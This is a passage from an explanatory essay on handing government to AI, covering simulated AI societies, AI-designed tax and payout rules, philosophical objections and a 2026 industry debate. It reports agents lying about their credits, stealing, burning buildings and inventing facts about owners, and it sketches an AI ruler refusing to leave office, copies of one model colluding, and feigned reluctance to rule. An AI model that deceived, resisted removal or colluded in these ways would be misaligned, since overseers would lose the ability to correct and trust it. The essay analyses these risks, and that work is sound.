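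Human rulers still decide what becomes law in the Emirates, so their AI is an adviser. Better drafting could be very useful, for example by finding laws that contradict each other. The promised speed would be harder to achieve in a country with a powerful elected parliament, where lawmakers spend much of their time on argument and compromise rather than drafting.

### What these cases can show about AGI

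Most of the systems in the scandals were far simpler than AGI. Robodebt relied on division, and a current chatbot could explain why that was wrong. An AGI handling the same cases would probably have noticed people who worked for half the year and asked them about it. It could also have phoned the people who ignored MiDAS's questionnaires. Many of the individual mistakes in Australia and Michigan are therefore poor evidence about what AGI would do.

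The decisions behind those mistakes are better evidence. The Australian government's own lawyers had told it that averaging might be unlawful, so it did not need a cleverer machine to find that out. Dutch officials and judges defended the all-or-nothing rule for years. An obedient AGI might have enforced such rules faster and written more persuasive letters. An AGI that refused unlawful orders could have stopped Robodebt at the start. But someone would have to decide when it may refuse, and its refusals would limit the control that Ball expects leaders to gain.

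Some scholars think human officials provide a protection that software cannot. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that carrying out laws legitimately and keeping the state stable both depend on officials who can make moral judgements. In its account, AI might improve one while damaging the other, but this is not inevitable. Robodebt partly supports the case for human officials. Taylor recognised an injustice and spoke up, which the software could not do, but her managers carried on with the scheme for more than two years.

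Human officials were formally responsible in all of these cases, so none was a test of an AI-governed society. That responsibility mattered most after things went wrong. Amato could go to court, the Dutch parliament could bring down a government, and Michigan's claimants could sue the agency. These checks all came from outside the office that ran the system, and often took years. If the same AI also staffed the courts and the ombudsman's office, a citizen with a false debt might be appealing to a copy of the system that issued it.

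## What do experiments with simulated societies show?

No country has given AI systems the final say over its laws, so researchers have to build small artificial societies to study what would happen if one did. In some experiments, they put AI agents together and watch how they organise themselves, and in others they have an AI set the rules for simulated agents or real people. The agent markets that Microsoft and Anthropic tested were similar, except that the companies had already decided that everyone would trade.

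### Agreeing on a word

Sternberg's account of how words first caught on is easy to turn into a game. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a language model play it. A program repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see only its last five games and was not told that it belonged to a group.

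With three of the four models, the whole population settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement. Nobody chose the letter or told the agents to agree as a group, so the result passes Sternberg's test for spontaneous order. But reaching agreement takes very little intelligence, since players in a simple mathematical model of the game do so in much the same way by only remembering which words have worked.

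In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents had no significant preference on their first turn, yet some populations ended up with one letter much more often than the other. The bias came from how agents reacted to earlier games. After one pair of failed games, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M 85 per cent of the time, but after the same games with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Differences like this added up as agents kept meeting, so testing each agent alone would not have revealed which letter the group would favour.

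The researchers then added agents that always used the rival letter. One such agent in a population of 48 was enough to overturn the weaker convention among Llama 3 agents, whereas Llama 2 agents could keep their convention until two-thirds of the population had switched. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about a quarter. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and their thresholds differ too much to be of much use in predicting what a current model would do. The results do suggest that someone who controls a few agents that never switch could sometimes change the habits of many others.

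Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might be repeating their training data. When they showed a model the instructions, it answered that this was a coordination game, that players should repeat a successful choice and that they would converge. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that every model they asked answered that it was playing against a single opponent. If each pair had stuck to its first success, different pairs would have kept different letters and the population would never have agreed. This is a good answer for a game about arbitrary letters, but it helps less with experiments about taxes or elections, because the training data contain a great deal about how people usually do these things.

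### Sharing a lake

Agents in the letter game had no reason to disagree, but in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), each of five agents could gain by taking more than its share. In the paper's simulation, GovSim, the agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If each agent catches 10 tons, 50 are left and the lake refills. If each catches 15, only 25 are left, which grow to 50, and a second catch of that size would empty the lake. Two other versions, about a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

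Piatti and colleagues measured how often the resource lasted for 12 months. GPT-4o, the best of the 15 models, made it last that long in 8 of 15 runs, and most models never did. When the researchers added a newcomer with instructions to care only about its own profit, GPT-4o succeeded in 5 of 15 runs. Agents overused the resource less when they could talk to each other. They also did better when an extra prompt, quoted in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), told them the largest sustainable catch and warned that the resource would shrink if everyone took more. In that case, the researchers had done part of the agents' reasoning for them.

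Those models are now obsolete, but better reasoning does not seem to have solved the problem. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5, in simulations where agents with unequal power share a resource. Several models answered questions about the resource almost perfectly but still exhausted it sooner than other models.

Better laws might still help agents when improving their arithmetic does not. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents in a similar fishery write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. Any law that passed ran automatically in every round. Each agent needed seven units of fish a round and dropped out permanently if its catch and savings fell short. Rehm tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, running each five times.

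When fish were plentiful, communities with laws got through 12 rounds without anyone starving in 30 of 40 runs, compared with 21 of 40 for communities without laws. The difference could be due to chance, because it is not statistically significant after correcting for the six such comparisons Rehm made.

Laws had almost no effect when fish were scarce. In the harshest version, the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 units a round, while five agents needed 35. Four agents would need exactly 28, so a group could save itself by expelling one member early. Agents often proposed this, but across all the conditions they passed only 1.6 per cent of the expulsion bills whose preview named the agent to be expelled.

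Rehm then put versions of one expulsion law to a vote, varying only when its effects would occur. When the preview showed a named agent leaving at once, 8 per cent of voters approved, compared with 55 per cent when the expulsion would happen in a later crisis. Showing voters the full text of the law did not eliminate the difference. Whoever designs the ballot in such a society would have a lot of influence over its laws.

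Rehm also tried a dictator, an agent that could pass laws without a vote. Communities then survived the harshest version in 6 of 40 runs, compared with 1 of 40 under majority rule, a difference that again could be chance. A treasury of 100 units raised the figure to 11, and in 10 of those runs all five members remained at the end. The treasury could cover a shortage of seven units a round for all 12 rounds, so the agents had much less need to decide whom to expel. In this fishery, savings seem to have mattered at least as much as who made the laws.

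### Villages and towns

The company Altera put agents into the video game Minecraft, where they could build, farm and trade. *Project Sid* (2024) describes these simulations, which had between 10 and more than 1,000 agents. In one, 30 agents spent 20 minutes in a village with identical instructions to survive and build it up together, according to 虎嗅网's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site. The researchers sorted the agents' activities into 15 jobs, such as farmer, miner and guard. When they removed the software that helped agents work out one another's goals, the agents did more similar work and kept switching tasks.

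Nobody assigned the jobs, but the goal researchers gave each village affected which jobs appeared. Agents became scouts in a village told to strengthen its defences, and curators and collectors in one told to develop the arts. A language model's training data already describes museums as having curators, so this is weak evidence that agents can invent a division of labour.

In another Project Sid experiment, about 25 agents lived under a constitution that required them to pay a fifth of their goods as tax into a common store. The researchers added a few agents to campaign for or against the tax, then let the other agents vote on amendments. These agents mostly paid what the law required, and they paid less after opponents of the tax had campaigned and the law had changed. They could follow a law and amend it, but the researchers had supplied the constitution, the election and the campaigners.

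*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer experiment that gave agents more ways to harm one another. It ran five towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The agents had over 120 tools for moving around, talking, writing and passing laws. They could also steal, punch and burn down buildings, although the town's constitution forbade these acts. Agents died if they ran out of energy, which they bought with credits, and a 70 per cent vote could expel them.

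| Model in the town | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 |
| All four models | 3 | 237 or 352 |

The crime figures for the single-model towns come from 虎嗅网, which also reports 352 crimes for the mixed town, although the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. Fortune (2026) reports that the Grok town died out within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents rarely broke the law, but they never voted and did not earn enough credits to stay alive.

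Ten agents with separate memories and roles shared each town and voted on its laws. Fortune describes each town as governed by a different AI, which misleadingly suggests that one system was in charge. The Claude town was the most orderly. Its agents added 32 articles to the constitution, but 98 per cent of their votes were in favour, so there was little sign of disagreement. They also lied more than the agents in any other town. The researchers confirmed from the accounts 18 cases in which a Claude agent asked others for credits and claimed to have none when it still had some.

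Agents also behaved differently when they shared a town with other models. Crimes made up 4.6 per cent of the Grok agents' actions in their own town but only 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. A Claude agent in the mixed town stole twice, both times from an arsonist who had burned down its home. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's good behaviour depends partly on its neighbours, as the letter game also suggests. But the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and the Grok town collapsed so early that its crime rate covers four violent days, compared with a much longer period for the mixed town.

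The experiment is poor evidence about which company's AI would govern best, but better evidence that the same constitution can produce very different societies. The figures come from one run of each town, although Akkil and colleagues say repeated runs had broadly similar outcomes. They used cheap models instead of the companies' best ones, and they warn against reading the results as a ranking.

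### How much of Moltbook was spontaneous?

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, seemed to be a much larger society that no researcher had arranged. People connected their agents to it, and the agents posted, commented and voted. Within days, news outlets were reporting on posts about machine consciousness, new religions and hostility to humans.

Agents usually visit such a site on a regular schedule, so irregular posting suggests that a person is telling the agent what to do. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used this to trace the most famous posts and found that none of the viral trends began with a clearly autonomous agent. After owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, the trends that people had started became 2.5 to 7 times less common, as one would expect if those trends depended on people to keep them going. The timing of posts can't prove who wrote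 them, but together these findings make it likely that people staged most of the culture that reporters found striking.

Ordinary behaviour on the site was less dramatic. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that agents hardly ever argued or returned one another's attention, and that communities rarely stuck to their topics. Agents changed their behaviour overnight when the site's firm rules changed, but largely ignored its softer advice. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), covering the first three and a half days, found that a few agents did much of the posting and that short chains of contacts linked most agents. Human networks share these features, but so do many other kinds of network, and the author could not confirm that every post came from an autonomous agent.

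*MoltNet* (2026) makes the best case that some real social order existed. It followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes, adopted the habits of the communities they posted in, and objected when others broke those habits. This fits the letter game, in which agents picked up a convention from their partners. These behaviors fall far short of founding a religion, and the agents may have been following instructions from their owners or the site.

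Agents may organise more usefully when they have real tasks to do. In June 2026, 239 residents of a temporary community in California each brought an agent that looked for people its owner might want to meet. According to 虎嗅网, the agents suggested 572 meetings over four weeks, and both people accepted 147 of them. The agents also wrote 469 posts on a forum that residents built for them, and drafted a charter for themselves. But records showed that two agents who seemed to be talking to each other on the forum were using the same account, and some agents invented facts about their owners. The accepted meetings are better evidence of a working social order than the charter, because both people had to decide that each meeting was worth their time.

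Agents have also organised themselves without authorisation in a real incident involving OpenAI's systems, as METR reported in August 2026.

### Letting an AI write the rules

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, trained an AI planner to set taxes for other AI agents. In the main simulated economy, four or ten agents gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for money. The agents were not language models and had not been trained on text about taxes. They learned by trial and error how to earn the most after tax for the least work, while the planner learned which tax rates produced the best society.

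Training the agents and the planner at once is difficult, because the best tax depends on how people work, and people work differently when the tax changes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how the researchers dealt with this by letting the agents get used to random taxes before the planner started to learn. In a very simple economy, the planner then found nearly the same taxes as economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which is known to give the best answer there. In the more complicated economies, it did better than the alternatives, including Saez's formula.

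The planner scored each society by multiplying its total income by a measure of equality between 0 and 1. Suppose one tax schedule produces an income of 1,000 and an equality of 0.5, and another produces 800 and 0.7. The first scores 500 and the second 560, so the planner would choose the second. If the researchers had based the score on total income alone, it would have chosen the first. The researchers therefore had to choose the goal, although the planner was very good at finding taxes that suited it.

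*The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier paper on the system, reports that the planner's taxes worked well even though the agents learned to avoid tax by shifting income between tax periods. But the agents could use only the ways of avoiding tax that the program allowed. They could not hide money abroad, emigrate or lobby for an exemption. When the team tried the AI's taxes on paid human players in a simplified version of the game, the taxes balanced equality and income about as well as Saez's formula, which they had beaten in the simulation. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), says that its authors do not endorse using policies learned in their simulation for actual policymaking.

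In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind had groups of four play an investment game for real money. Each player started with some coins and decided how many to put into a shared fund, which then grew. Players tried two rules for dividing the fund, one designed by an AI and one by humans, and then voted for one of them.

Suppose one player has 10 coins, three have 2 each, and the fund grows by 60 per cent. If everyone pays in all their coins, the 16 coins become 25.6. Dividing them equally gives each player 6.4, so the rich player loses 3.6 coins and will probably stop paying in. Dividing them in proportion to what each player paid in gives the rich player 16 and the others 3.2 each, which preserves the original inequality.

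The AI's rule divided the money mainly by what share of their own coins players contributed. A poor player who paid in 2 out of 2 coins was treated as contributing as much as a rich player who paid in 10 out of 10, while someone who kept most of their coins got little back. The rule won a majority of votes against rules designed by human players and against several standard ones, including equal shares. The Habermas Machine also has to win votes, but it only drafts statements, whereas this AI decided who got the money.

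Of these experiments, Koster's is the best evidence that people might freely choose rules designed by an AI, but it doesn't show that the rules were fair. An AI trained to win majority votes can be rewarded for favoring three poor players at the expense of one rich one, and it could learn to exploit other minorities in the same way. The players also understood the game and could easily see how they had done, whereas it is much harder for citizens to see how a national budget affects them.

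### How far do the results carry over?

A simulated town may have elections and a constitution because the language models running its agents learned about them from human writing. This matters a great deal for predicting how people would behave, but less for predicting what AI agents would do, since companies are likely to build those agents from similar models. But agents that copy human institutions are poor evidence about the new institutions that AGI might produce.

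Researchers may also steer the agents towards the result they want to study. 虎嗅网 reports a September 2026 review of 576 AI social simulations from 350 papers. In 65 per cent of the review's tests, models could identify from the instructions what the researchers were studying, and about half of the prompts contained restrictions strong enough to affect or determine the outcome. When the reviewers reran five well-known experiments without these problems, the group behaviour often disappeared or reversed. Results such as the curators in Project Sid therefore need to be repeated with more neutral instructions before anyone relies on them.

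*Internal vs. External* (2026), which compares ways of writing constitutions for agents, has an unusually clear example of such instructions. The agents' prompt states that an overseer eliminates the lowest contributor every ten turns, and it recommends gathering and depositing resources before communicating. If the agents then work hard, they are mostly following instructions. In Rehm's fishery, adding one sentence could raise the share of agents willing to vote for their own removal from 2.5 to 91 per cent, so a small choice of wording can determine what a simulated society seems to value.

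The experiments also leave out most of the work of enforcing laws. When Rehm's agents pass a catch limit, the program applies it, and an agent in Emergence World who is not at the town hall cannot vote. Real governments depend on police, clerks and taxpayers who may refuse to cooperate. The simulations may be a better guide to a state whose police and offices are automated than to any state that exists now, though someone could still attack the machines.

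Simulated citizens have few ways to resist. They can break some laws, and in the fishery and the towns they can starve, but they can't move to a better-run town or overthrow the researchers who control the program. Real people who dislike a government can emigrate, strike or rebel. Koster's players came closest to that power because they could vote against the AI's rule. But the researchers ran the vote, the games were short, and a bad rule cost the players only a little money.

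## Should people hand government to a superintelligence, and could they take it back?

Even if engineers built a superintelligence that knew enough to govern, pursued sensible aims and could carry out its decisions, people would still have to decide whether to put it in charge. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that AI in positions of control might serve people's interests better than human politicians do. He thinks people should put their own interests first, and he rejects the successionist view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even if humans suffer or die out as a result.

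Alexander treats the state as a service provider that supplies public order, coordination and redistribution. If robots collected rubbish more safely and cleanly than people, towns would use them, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently. But a town can cancel its contract with a rubbish company because the courts and police will back the town. Cancelling would be much harder if the company also ran the courts and police.

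### What an AI ruler could prevent

The largest gain might be an end to wars between states. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war harms both sides so much. Suppose two states want a province worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war for it, and the fighting would do 20 worth of damage to each. Each can expect 30 from a war (half of 100, minus 20), so both would do better with any peaceful division that gives each more than 30.

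The two governments may still fight if they disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has an 80 per cent chance, each expects 60 from a war, and no division of 100 can give both 60. They may also fight if one expects the other to grow stronger and break the deal later. A superintelligence that ruled both states could inspect their armies and punish whichever side broke an agreement, which would remove both causes.

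In 2006 Nick Bostrom defined a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, strong enough to prevent any threat to its supremacy. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligence. Any of these could stop arms races because it would have no rivals. States spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and a singleton could put much of that to better use. It could also slow AI development everywhere at once, so nobody would lose ground by being careful.

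These gains require power over every major state. A superintelligence that governed only one country would not end the race, and rivals might attack that country before its AI could dominate them. Bostrom also recognised that if a singleton goes wrong, the whole civilisation does too.

Better judgement in a crisis could also save many lives, but people have sometimes judged better than machines. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. A superintelligence would make far fewer mistakes than that system did, but if it had the final say, nobody could overrule it when it was wrong.

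### Who would command the soldiers?

Alexander's argument for handover relies more on the lack of a stable alternative than on efficiency. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he thinks a ruler's need for workers and soldiers protects everyone else. Once AI can replace both, whoever commands the military AI could seize power and keep it.

He thinks dividing the command among several people does not help much. If the president, the speaker of the House and the military chiefs all had to approve every order, they could take over together. Requiring 51 per cent of voters to approve each order with a private digital key might prevent this, but he doubts that any country would adopt such a rule.

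He therefore suggests building military AI that is loyal to democracy and not to any person or group. He counts this as a form of handover, because the government would ultimately depend on the machines' values. It is the weakest of his five proposals, and he calls it "Kemalist AI", presumably after the Turkish officers who saw themselves as guardians of Kemal Atatürk's republic. Soldiers who decide when democracy is in danger can overrule the voters, as those officers did when they forced out four elected governments between 1960 and 1997, hanging the prime minister after the first coup. AI soldiers might be safer if they could only refuse unlawful orders and never act on their own initiative, but whoever trained them could secretly make them loyal to himself.

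In Alexander's second proposal, a constitutional amendment lets an AI run for president. He imagines a future version of Claude that is wiser than the human candidates, cannot lie and wants only to serve the public. He expects readers to object that it would turn out to be evil, and asks them to assume it wouldn't. Anyone who accepts these assumptions has good reason to vote for it, at least for one term, but real voters would have to judge whether the assumptions were true.

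The third proposal gives each citizen a personal AI that learns their political views and votes for them. The AI could spend thousands of hours negotiating with other people's AIs, and the citizen could override it on any issue. According to Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, the two strongest proposals are called "Night Watchman" and "God".

An AI president could still lose an election, and Congress and the courts could still block its decisions, so a country with one would not be fully governed by AI. The main objections to handing government to an AI apply much more strongly when nobody can remove it or block its decisions.

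### Does knowing best give anyone the right to rule?

The philosopher David Estlund thinks that even a ruler who knows best may lack the authority to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he replies to the would-be expert ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor usually knows better than her patient which operation he needs, but she may not operate without his consent.

Estlund accepts that political questions can have right answers and that some people know them better than others. But he holds that power over others needs a justification that no reasonable person could reject, and he doubts that any method of choosing wise rulers meets this standard. If a country gave graduates extra votes, for example, someone could reasonably suspect that graduates shared hidden biases that outweighed their knowledge. People could suspect the same of an AI trained by one company.

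A superintelligence might overcome part of this objection. Graduates as a group have no record of governing well, but an AI could publish thousands of forecasts and show that they came true. It would eventually become unreasonable to doubt the AI's competence, but people might still reasonably doubt its aims, since they can agree about what a policy will do and still disagree about whether they want it.

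Estlund also thinks authority sometimes exists without consent. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders an uninjured passenger to help the wounded. She has authority over him even if he doesn't accept it, because it would be wrong of him not to. Supporters of handover could argue that people would likewise have a duty to obey an AI that could prevent a nuclear war. That seems a good argument for giving it emergency powers. But the attendant's authority covers only the rescue and ends when the rescue does, so the comparison would not justify letting an AI set taxes for the next century.

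John Danaher, a philosopher at the University of Galway, raised a related problem in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He uses "algocracy" to mean government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions. People can contest a decision only if they can follow the reasons for it, and the best algorithms may be too complicated for that. Danaher considered keeping such systems out of government, but this would sacrifice their benefits. He also considered helping people understand them through human review or new technology. He doubted that either approach would solve the problem.

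In *Will AI turn voters into livestock?*, the political scientist Mari-Liis Jakobson repeats the historian Yuval Noah Harari's comparison of people governed by AI to cattle. A cow can observe people, but it knows nothing about the financial markets and laws that determine its fate. People living under an AI's laws might understand just as little.

Few citizens understand their country's tax code now, and an AI could explain it better than any ministry does. But the explanation would be hard to check. Opposition parties and journalists can question a minister because they are about as clever as the minister. Only another system of similar ability could tell whether a superintelligence had given its real reasons.

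Other critics object to what people would lose by not governing themselves. In 1861, John Stuart Mill considered nearly the same case. He pointed out that defenders of a good despot need one who is also all-seeing, and supposed for the sake of argument that such a despot existed. Mill thought the despot's subjects would stop thinking seriously about public affairs, because their opinions would have no effect, and would become passive in private life too. Jakobson holds that democracy is people's right to decide what kind of society they live in, even though their decisions are often slow and contradictory. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo complains that even optimistic visions of life after AGI leave little room for self-determination.

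People who organise can change a law together, but under an AI with the final say they could only petition for the change. Self-rule is therefore valuable, even though each person might lose very little control by giving it up, since one voter among millions almost never changes the result of an election. But it probably doesn't outweigh everything else. Someone whose children would otherwise die in a war might gladly give up voting to save them.

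### Can people remove a bad ruler?

Karl Popper's objection matters even to someone who cares only about results. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he criticised Plato for asking who should rule, because that question invites the answer "the best". Popper preferred to ask how institutions could stop bad or incompetent rulers from doing too much damage. He used "democracy" for a government that people can remove without bloodshed, for example by an election, and "tyranny" for one they can remove only by a successful revolution.

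By Popper's test, an AI ruler that nobody could dismiss would be a tyrant, however kind and brilliant it was. Electing it by referendum would not change this. Popper discussed the possibility that a majority might vote for a tyrant. Such a vote would take away the means of correcting the decision, and it would bind people not yet born.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much removal can matter. Count keeping human government as 0. Suppose a handover has a 70 per cent chance of gaining 1 and a 30 per cent chance of losing 5. If people can't withdraw, the expected value is

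0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8.

If they can stop a failure after losing only 0.5, it is

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = +0.55.

People would need to be more than 83 per cent sure of success to justify handing government to the AI if they could not take it back, but only 33 per cent sure if they could. The AI is equally likely to govern well in both cases.

Withdrawal might also fail. If *r* is the chance that it works, the expected value becomes −0.8 + 1.35*r*, which is positive only when *r* is above about 59 per cent. So a right to withdraw that would probably fail does not justify the gamble.

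Voters might also dismiss an AI that was governing well. If that simply brought back human government, at a value of 0, the reversible handover would still have a slightly positive expected value even if voters made this mistake three times out of four.

Alexander would dispute the assumption that human government is worth 0. He thinks if politics keeps getting worse at its recent rate for another fifty years, the result will probably be dictatorship, civil war or annihilation. If staying with human government were worth −1, even the irreversible handover, at −0.8, would be better. Much of the disagreement over handover therefore depends on how dangerous people think human rule will become. But the reversible handover would be much better than either, so even a pessimist about politics should look for a way to do that first.

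A failure might also come long after the handover. Alexander says that the defenders of freedom have to win every time because a would-be dictator has to succeed only once. Similarly, an AI ruler that keeps receiving upgrades would have to remain safe after every one. If it had a 1 per cent chance of going wrong each year, it would have a 95 per cent chance of passing a five-year trial but only a 61 per cent chance of still governing well after fifty years.

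### What would make withdrawal credible?

People might have a legal right to dismiss a governing AI but depend on it so much that dismissing it would harm them more than keeping it. Suppose that returning to human government would do 1 unit of harm in the first year, while former officials still remembered their jobs, and 10 units after fifty years. Citizens who compared their options would put up with any misgovernment that harmed them less than returning would. After fifty years, the AI could therefore do ten times as much harm before they had reason to dismiss it.

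Loss of skill could quite quickly make it harder for people to take government back. In a 2025 study of four Polish medical centres, doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of them before the centres introduced AI. After the doctors had been using AI for some patients, they found growths in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without it. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the fall. Still, judges and officials who spent years approving an AI's work might lose their skills in a similar way. To help preserve those skills, a government could have people decide a random share of cases without AI, though this would cost money and people would sometimes make worse decisions than the AI.

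Britain's departure from the European Union shows how slow withdrawal can be even in good conditions. Britain had a legal right to leave and had kept its own parliament, courts and civil service. Leaving still took more than three and a half years after the referendum. A country that had handed government to an AI and closed its ministries would have to rebuild them first, perhaps while the AI it no longer trusted was running the power supply.

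Time limits help only if someone can enforce them. Roman dictators traditionally served for up to six months. In a dialogue about AI rule published by Koenfucius, Claude suggests that an AI ruler should follow Cincinnatus, who gave up absolute power once the crisis was over and went back to his farm. But the Roman limit failed in the first century BC, when Sulla and Julius Caesar had armies loyal to them. In 1933 Germany's Enabling Act let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament for four years. By 1937 the Nazis controlled parliament, which renewed the act.

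Under an AI ruler, machines might also handle enforcement. Alexander's democratic soldiers could refuse to obey an AI president that had lost an election. But if the president and the soldiers were copies of the same model, a flaw that made the president refuse to leave office might also make the soldiers support it. Using systems from different developers and keeping people in physical control of some data centres and power stations would reduce this risk, though rival systems might still cooperate against people.

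Rehearsals would help to show whether people could still run the government without the AI. A government could take one department back from the AI for a month each year, with voters or a court choosing which. This would reveal missing records and keep staff in practice. It would be weaker evidence of whether the AI would give up control, because the AI might cooperate with a month's rehearsal but resist permanent removal.

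Koenfucius's dialogue also notes that capability can be measured, while good faith is much harder to verify. In it, Claude warns against any AI that is eager to rule. The warning is sensible, but reluctance proves little, because an AI that wanted power would have reason to appear reluctant.

### The dispute of November and December 2026

By late 2026, employees and executives of AI companies were publicly arguing about handover. On 11 November, Teslo described a conversation with someone who builds AI at one of the large companies. This person thought that once superintelligence arrived, the only option left would be rule by an AI, which he hoped would be benevolent. He did not prefer this outcome, but he feared human extinction more. He fits Dean Ball's description of the "silent consensus", in which people expect AI rule without necessarily wanting it.

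Several executives rejected the idea. NDTV Profit reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month, "I want people to have the agency over the future". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". According to Common Dreams, Wang warned of losing control to a superintelligence but thought the industry could build technology that gave everyone more agency if companies left their "default path". The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian replied that Wang had neither described the other path nor said that Meta would slow down.

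On 25 November, the news site Axios reported that some Anthropic employees held the view these executives were attacking, according to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*. Axios's unnamed sources described a consensus among some employees associated with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that humans will and should safely hand over authority, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. The claim concerned "some decision-making power", which could mean anything from scheduling trains to making laws. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had consistently supported human oversight and that the company trains Claude to preserve it.

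Amodei called the accusation absurd. In a statement reproduced by NDTV Profit, he says that handing government to AI is a terrible idea and that the argument against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". He would reject autocracy even if it made better decisions, because he thinks people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He distinguishes government from tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug, which he often wants AI to do from start to finish.

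The most direct evidence on the other side is an old company slide that came out during litigation. A critic in the newsletter Obsolete attributes it to the co-founder Jared Kaplan and quotes a question from it about what Anthropic's "vision for a better world (utopia ruled by god in a box)" would be in 5, 10 or 15 years. The slide is evidence that someone senior once used the phrase, but only weak evidence of what the company wants now, since it is several years old and may have been partly a joke. Ball told Axios that support for handover, or resignation to it, is extremely common in AI safety circles. He did not say that Amodei shares that view, and he works for a competitor.

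Both sides also accused each other of bad motives, though the accusations don't show whether anyone was lying. Amodei said that some chief executives repeat slogans about human control for commercial and political reasons, while their products automate as much work as Anthropic's. Yeni Şafak, citing Axios, reported that rivals privately worried that talk of ceding control would strengthen political opposition to AI.

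The critic in Obsolete makes a different complaint, which applies even if Amodei sincerely opposes AI rule. The critic argues that if Amodei wants democratic control, the public should first decide whether companies may build AI that replaces human labour at all. In September, Amodei told CBS that he could accept joint oversight by a group of elected governments, but that setting it up would take years. He has also written that extremely powerful AI could arrive as early as 2027. The critic's point about timing is strong, because oversight that arrives several years after the technology might be too late to have much effect, and Amodei could then have helped to bring about AI rule despite opposing it.

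The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz opposes handover too, but he thinks most other opponents have no workable alternative. In *AI #197*, he predicts that once superintelligence exists, strong forces will push people towards handing over control, and every known way of avoiding it will look even worse. He writes that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." He concludes that companies should stop trying to build superintelligence if nobody can say how people would stay in charge of it, even when it does what its makers intend.

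This criticism of Wang's statement is fair, but it does not apply to people who would refuse to build superintelligence. Fithian wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately, while governments negotiate an agreement with China. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States. Nobody knows whether governments could enforce a worldwide ban, but it is at least a definite alternative. A framework limiting what AI may decide would be another, if people could make it last.

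### Would the public accept rule by AI?

Public support for AI rule depends heavily on the question asked. In 2019 IE University in Madrid found that a quarter of Europeans favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country. Two years later it asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Support was 51 per cent among Europeans overall and 66 per cent among Spaniards, but 69 per cent of people in Britain were against. Three-quarters of Chinese respondents supported the idea, while 60 per cent of Americans opposed it.

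The new wording probably explains much of the rise in support from a quarter to a half. Some people would like fewer politicians regardless of who or what replaced them. The second question also left other human members in parliament, so its supporters had not agreed to let AI make the final decisions. Both surveys came before ChatGPT, and opinion may have changed since.

The more recent Blue Rose Research poll has the opposite bias, because its main question compared people under AI rule to pets. Koenfucius reports that AI would also do nearly all the work in that scenario, so some people may have said no for that reason. The poll's other question, about a benevolent superintelligence, is better evidence of what people think about giving AI power.

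In an experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020), 572 people judged different ways of setting the European Union's budget. They thought an AI that decided alone was less legitimate than the existing institutions. When AI and politicians decided together, people rated the process and its results about as legitimate as under the existing system, though they thought it gave citizens less of a say.

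Pollsters could test Popper's point by asking half the respondents, "Would you support an AI making the final decisions on laws and taxes if voters could replace it every four years?" The other half would get the same question with "if voters could never replace it". Much higher support for the first version would suggest that people object mainly to permanence. If support were equally low for both, they would seem to object to AI rule itself.

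### What "playing God" objects to

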